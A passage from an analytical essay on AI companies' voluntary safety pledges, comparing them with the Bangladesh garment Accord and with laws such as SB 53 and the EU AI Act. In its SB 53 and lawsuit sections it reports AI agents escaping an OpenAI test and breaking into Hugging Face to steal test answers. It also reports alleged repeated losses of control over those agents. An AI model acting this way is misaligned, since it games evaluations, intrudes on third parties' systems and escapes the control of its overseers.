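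If Huang is right, the companies mainly need reassurance about what the others are doing, and honest audits could provide it if the companies shared the results. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it thought careful developers would fall behind, and that reasoning is closer to the harder game. In that case, companies would only learn from an audit without a penalty that their competitors were going fast too.

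### Are such pledges better than nothing?

Defenders of the accord describe it as a step towards solving the problem. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei, who wants much stricter rules, both called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

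A joint pledge can establish a norm even if nobody enforces it. Before the Seoul summit, most companies had no safety framework. After the deadline, a large developer without one had to explain itself to journalists, and its staff could point to competitors that had written one. The rapid spread of frameworks before the Paris summit is the best evidence that an unenforced pledge can change what companies do, at least when the task takes little effort, is visible and has a fixed deadline.

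Pledges can also supply ideas and wording for later laws. Legislators can see which duties companies accepted and which proved too vague to apply. Seoul's main requirement, a published safety framework, has since become a legal duty for large developers in California. A voluntary pledge may also outlast a binding rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments companies had made to the White House.

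Critics can also use a pledge. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without detailed information about its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The accusation had no obvious effect on Google's business, but the pledge let the parliamentarians accuse the company of breaking a promise, rather than only object to what it had done.

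The main danger is that a pledge replaces stronger measures. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race would reduce the risks. If politicians would otherwise have passed a good law, a weak pledge that satisfies them leaves the public worse off, even if every company keeps it.

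The accord probably did not displace a federal law in September 2026, since Congress was deadlocked and the president was opposed. Its signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that later lobbies against a bill requiring independent audits will have to explain why it objects to a duty it has already accepted.

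## Making a promise legally enforceable: the Bangladesh Accord and AI safety laws

None of the AI companies' three joint pledges gave anyone the right to take a company to court, but a pledge that clothing brands signed in 2013 did. On 24 April that year, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Auditors working under an industry code of conduct had visited at least two of the factories inside.

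Campaigners were asking brands for a binding safety agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed. Gap helped write one in 2011, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead. A fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory then killed 112 workers, Alford wrote in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013). Still, only two of the four companies needed for the agreement to take effect had signed by the time of the collapse. Its successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, began with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

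### A contract with the workers' unions

The brands signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. Under the agreement, an independent chief inspector examined the factories that supplied the brands. The factory, its workers' representatives and the brands received each report within two weeks, and the public could read it within six. The brands then had to make the factory carry out repairs on a fixed schedule and ensure it kept paying its workers for up to six months if it closed for the work. If the factory refused, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

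A union that thought a brand was neglecting these duties could complain to a committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country would enforce the arbitrator's decision.

Garment workers could not bring a case under the Accord themselves, but their unions could. By contrast, nobody could sue on behalf of the Americans whom Anthropic's Pentagon contract protected. An AI developer can also rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes, while no brand could amend the Accord on its own during its five-year term.

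Joint action also strengthened the threat to factories. Suppose a factory makes a yearly profit of 10 from each of eight brands, and repairs would cost 30. If one brand threatens to leave, losing that brand would cost the factory less than the repairs. If all eight must leave together, the factory stands to lose 80 a year, so it repairs the building.

A factory that has paid for sprinklers is open to hold-up, because its customers can then demand lower prices or take their orders elsewhere. The Accord therefore required brands to agree prices that made repairs affordable, and to keep up their orders for the first two years. But the duty to keep up orders applied only where the business was "commercially viable", and brands could easily dispute what a factory could afford. Mark Anner, who studies labour at Penn State University, reported in 2018 that the prices brands paid had fallen by 13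 per cent since the collapse, so factory owners had some reason to think that the promise on prices had failed.

The public also learned less about the brands' conduct than about the factories'. The Accord published a single list of suppliers but kept secret which brands bought from each factory, so a newspaper could find out that a building was dangerous without learning which brands it supplied.

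### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 the two union federations took two brands to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed to prices that let the suppliers afford the repairs. The arbitrators decided in September 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled within a few months. One agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund to support workers. The terms of the other settlement stayed confidential.

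The sum was almost as much as the Accord's largest members could owe in fees over five years, at a maximum of $500,000 a year. But both brands kept their names out of the proceedings, so paying did not damage their reputations. Because they settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how much a brand must pay a supplier to make repairs affordable. Other brands may have acted to avoid a similar case, but there is no way to count how many did.

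By spring 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards that inspectors found on their first visits to more than 1,600 sites. Many repairs were years late. Inspectors had also not been checking boilers when one exploded in July 2017 at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed more than ten people. The Accord added boilers to its inspection programme afterwards.

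### What the right to arbitrate added

Some companies hesitated to sign the Accord because they feared litigation, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)*. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart, Target and other mostly North American companies set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and told its members to stop buying from those that would not make repairs. But unions were not parties to the Alliance and could not take a member to arbitration.

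When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of needed repairs and that it had cut off 178 factories. Its repair rate was higher than the Accord's, but the comparison somewhat favours the Alliance, because its figure is from more than half a year later and covers fewer than half as many factories. Many of those factories also supplied Accord brands, so they faced the Accord's inspectors too. The Alliance's members may also have worked harder because critics kept comparing them with the Accord. Still, the repair rates don't support the idea that arbitration made the difference. Factories in both programmes stood to lose their customers, and that was probably what persuaded most owners to make the repairs.

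Researchers have had trouble separating the programmes' effects from those of other changes after the collapse. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used national labour surveys to compare garment workers with other workers before and after 2013, and found that garment workers' conditions improved. However, the government also raised the minimum wage in the same period, and foreign buyers became reluctant to use small subcontractors, so the improvement is the combined result of all these changes.

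Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia, ran an experiment with 84 factories in which Alliance companies enforced the law at a randomly chosen group first and at the rest later. Boudreau (2024) found that the first group complied better and became somewhat safer, with no clear loss of output. The improvement came mainly from factories that were already well managed. Pressure from buyers can evidently work without a union's right to arbitrate, at least for a requirement that costs as little as a committee.

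Arbitration dealt with the brands' promise rather than the factories'. The brands might tire of the expense once the public had forgotten Rana Plaza, and the two cases in The Hague suggest that some did. The unions and many of the brands signed a new binding agreement in 2018 and an international one in 2021, which later expanded to Pakistan.

### California holds developers to their own frameworks

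Under the Accord, an independent inspector decided what each factory had to fix. In California, each AI developer writes its own safety rules, and since January 2026 the state has been able to punish it for breaking them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something others can monitor and enforce.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to reduce that risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident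 that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments reduced it from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 was running at nearly $20 billion a year, so $1 million was less than half an hour's revenue. If the attorney general would detect one breach in ten, the expected fine for a breach is at most $100,000. By the keeping condition, that is too small to make a company delay a model by one day if the delay would cost it $5 million. But fines for several violations could add up to more, and a court's finding that a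 company had lied about safety might do far more damage than the fine.

SB 53 also does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. The company must publish and explain any important change within 30 days, but it needs nobody's permission to make one. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer can therefore comply by following an undemanding framework.

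Detection may be the larger weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

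Whistleblowers now have better protection than when OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who manage the most serious risks from reporting a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, and must give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. The attorney general's office was also "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

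### The first accusation under SB 53

The first public accusation that a company had broken the law came within six weeks of it taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The framework called for special safeguards against high-risk models deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

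OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said its framework was ambiguously worded, and that a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, though it admitted it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

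This is the problem of incomplete contracts again, except that the company wrote the whole contract. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but a company that can clarify its framework on the day it releases a model can choose the reading that permits the release. The law seems to address this danger partly. Its good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its compliance, but not a failure to comply, so OpenAI could still owe a penalty, though perhaps a small one, if it honestly misread its own framework.

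The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No ruling on the accusation had become public by early December.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test inside OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the test's answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

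SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but state officials said the most prominent loss of control since the law took effect fell below the threshold. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can also count, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Late amendments had limited some categories to incidents that did actual harm.

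Outsiders learned the details because OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. In return, the groups agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how well the company had responded.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI controls, as saying that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, though he thought the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays", which gives it an obvious reason to want its rivals to bear the same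 costs.

### New York and Europe

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York legislators first passed a version of their law, the RAISE Act, that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

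| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Varies with the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
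| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's. The Commission can also demand information, examine a model itself and restrict its sale in Europe. These powers raise both q and L. They are new, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

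### Suing over a misleading statement

The AI laws are recent, but it has long been illegal to deceive customers. American states can sue a company whose statements mislead the public, even if no law required those statements. Florida did so in June 2026, suing both OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing Altman puts some of the potential loss on the person who made the decisions.

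Penalties under these older laws can exceed SB 53's because a court may count each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

The difficulty is that most safety pledges contain little that a court could find false. A few invented examples show the range:

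| Statement | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Almost impossible to prove false, because it states no fact |
| "We aim to have much stronger security by next year" | That the company had no such aim when it said so |
| "We monitor every test around the clock" | That on some occasions nobody was monitoring a test |

American lawyers call the first kind puffery, praise that no reasonable person would rely on. The second kind is closer to a promise. A company that meant to keep it and later changed its mind has broken its word, but it did not deceive anyone when it spoke. Anthropic's old commitment to pause would probably be of this kind, especially because the company had reserved the right to amend it. Consumer law works best against the third kind, which describes what the company is doing now.

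California's case against OpenAI relies partly on statements of that third kind. The state sued on 16 November 2026, Barmann reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

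These are allegations, and OpenAI may be able to answer that its safeguards failed but that it did not lie about them. The title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, since it concerns the danger to other people's computers. If the state wins mainly on that claim, the outcome will be weak evidence of whether safety promises are enforceable.

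The state has also struggled to get information. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. However, a court can order a company to hand over documents, which readers of a voluntary safety framework cannot do. This power may prove to be the most useful part of such lawsuits, whether or not they lead to penalties.

Private groups can try the same route. In November the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The Fund and three other non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are asking a court to order the companies to change their conduct. Under California law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the conduct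 they complain about. That is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs who object that a company has exposed everyone to danger.

### Suing as an investor

Shareholders have stronger rights over what a company tells them. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 therefore gave outsiders a new reason to read its safety statements closely.

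Vague statements are weak grounds for investor lawsuits too. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a case against the health insurer Cigna, whose code of ethics had praised integrity and compliance while regulators were finding serious failings in its business. The court thought no reasonable investor would rely on such generic language.

Investors in the coal company Massey Energy did much better than Cigna's shareholders. Massey had told them that its accident rate was lower than the industry's. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The investors sued, alleging that the accident figures were false. A judge allowed their case to proceed, and they settled for $265 million. Massey's figures could be disproved, unlike the vague assurances Cigna had given.

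Even a successful shareholder lawsuit compensates investors for a fall in the share price, not the people who were harmed. If a company secretly drops a safeguard and its profits and share price rise, its shareholders have lost nothing and have no claim until somebody discovers the breach and the shares fall. A company can also protect itself by warning in its prospectus that it may change its policies, or that competition may force it to take more risk.

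### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company's lawyers will notice that claiming "integrity" was legally safer than stating an accident rate. If every precise promise can lead to a lawsuit, the company may stop making them.

Suppose an ambitious promise would earn a company goodwill worth 4, and the company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping it. With no penalty for breaking the promise, the company makes it. If it would have to pay 20 for breaking it, the expected penalty is 6, which is more than the goodwill is worth, so it doesn't make the promise. It may instead make a modest promise, worth 2 in goodwill, which it thinks it has a 98 per cent chance of keeping, because the expected penalty is only 0.4.

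This can leave the public better or worse off. Suppose the ambitious safeguard would be worth 100 to the public and the modest one 60. The modest promise is then worth about 59 on average. The ambitious one is worth 70 if the company would keep it seven times in ten without a penalty, but only 50 if competitive pressure would reduce that to five in ten. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

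The garment brands' behaviour fits both sides of the argument. Gap rejected a binding agreement and helped to found the Alliance, which unions could not enforce. But more than 200 brands accepted arbitration, after a disaster made refusing embarrassing. They also could not respond by promising less, because the Accord's text was the same for every brand.

Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. A suspicious reader could conclude that the company moved its enforceable promises into one document and then weakened the other.

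The dates do not fit that explanation well. Anthropic's staff had been discussing a version without the old commitment since January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. A maximum penalty of $1 million would also have been a weak reason to abandon the company's best-known promise, though the European fines are large enough to make its lawyers careful. The competitive pressure that Anthropic described seems a better explanation. Still, Anthropic's separate framework shows that a company will choose carefully which of its promises a regulator can enforce.

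Having two documents also lets the state punish a company for missing legal minimums without discouraging it from setting voluntary goals. The company can put what it is sure of achieving in the legal framework and its hopes in the voluntary one. If missing a goal in Anthropic's roadmap could lead to a fine, the company would probably publish fewer or easier goals, and outsiders would know less about its plans.

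The separation is not complete under SB 53. The law bars developers from making false statements in any document about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could violate it by falsely claiming to have met a voluntary goal. The law also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition, whatever Anthropic calls it. If a court agreed, the company might also owe penalties for breaking its voluntary policy, and other developers would have a reason to make theirs vaguer.

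Readers may also confuse the two documents, especially since their titles are similar. Each document would need to state plainly which promises the company could be fined for breaking.

The larger weakness is that companies write the legal minimum themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A state could prevent companies from lowering the minimum by writing it into law, as it does with building codes for fire doors. But engineers knew how to make a factory safe long before Rana Plaza, while there is much less agreement about how to make an advanced AI model safe. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before legislators settle on stricter rules. That will work only if companies report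 what goes wrong, and they did not have to report the largest incident of the law's first year.
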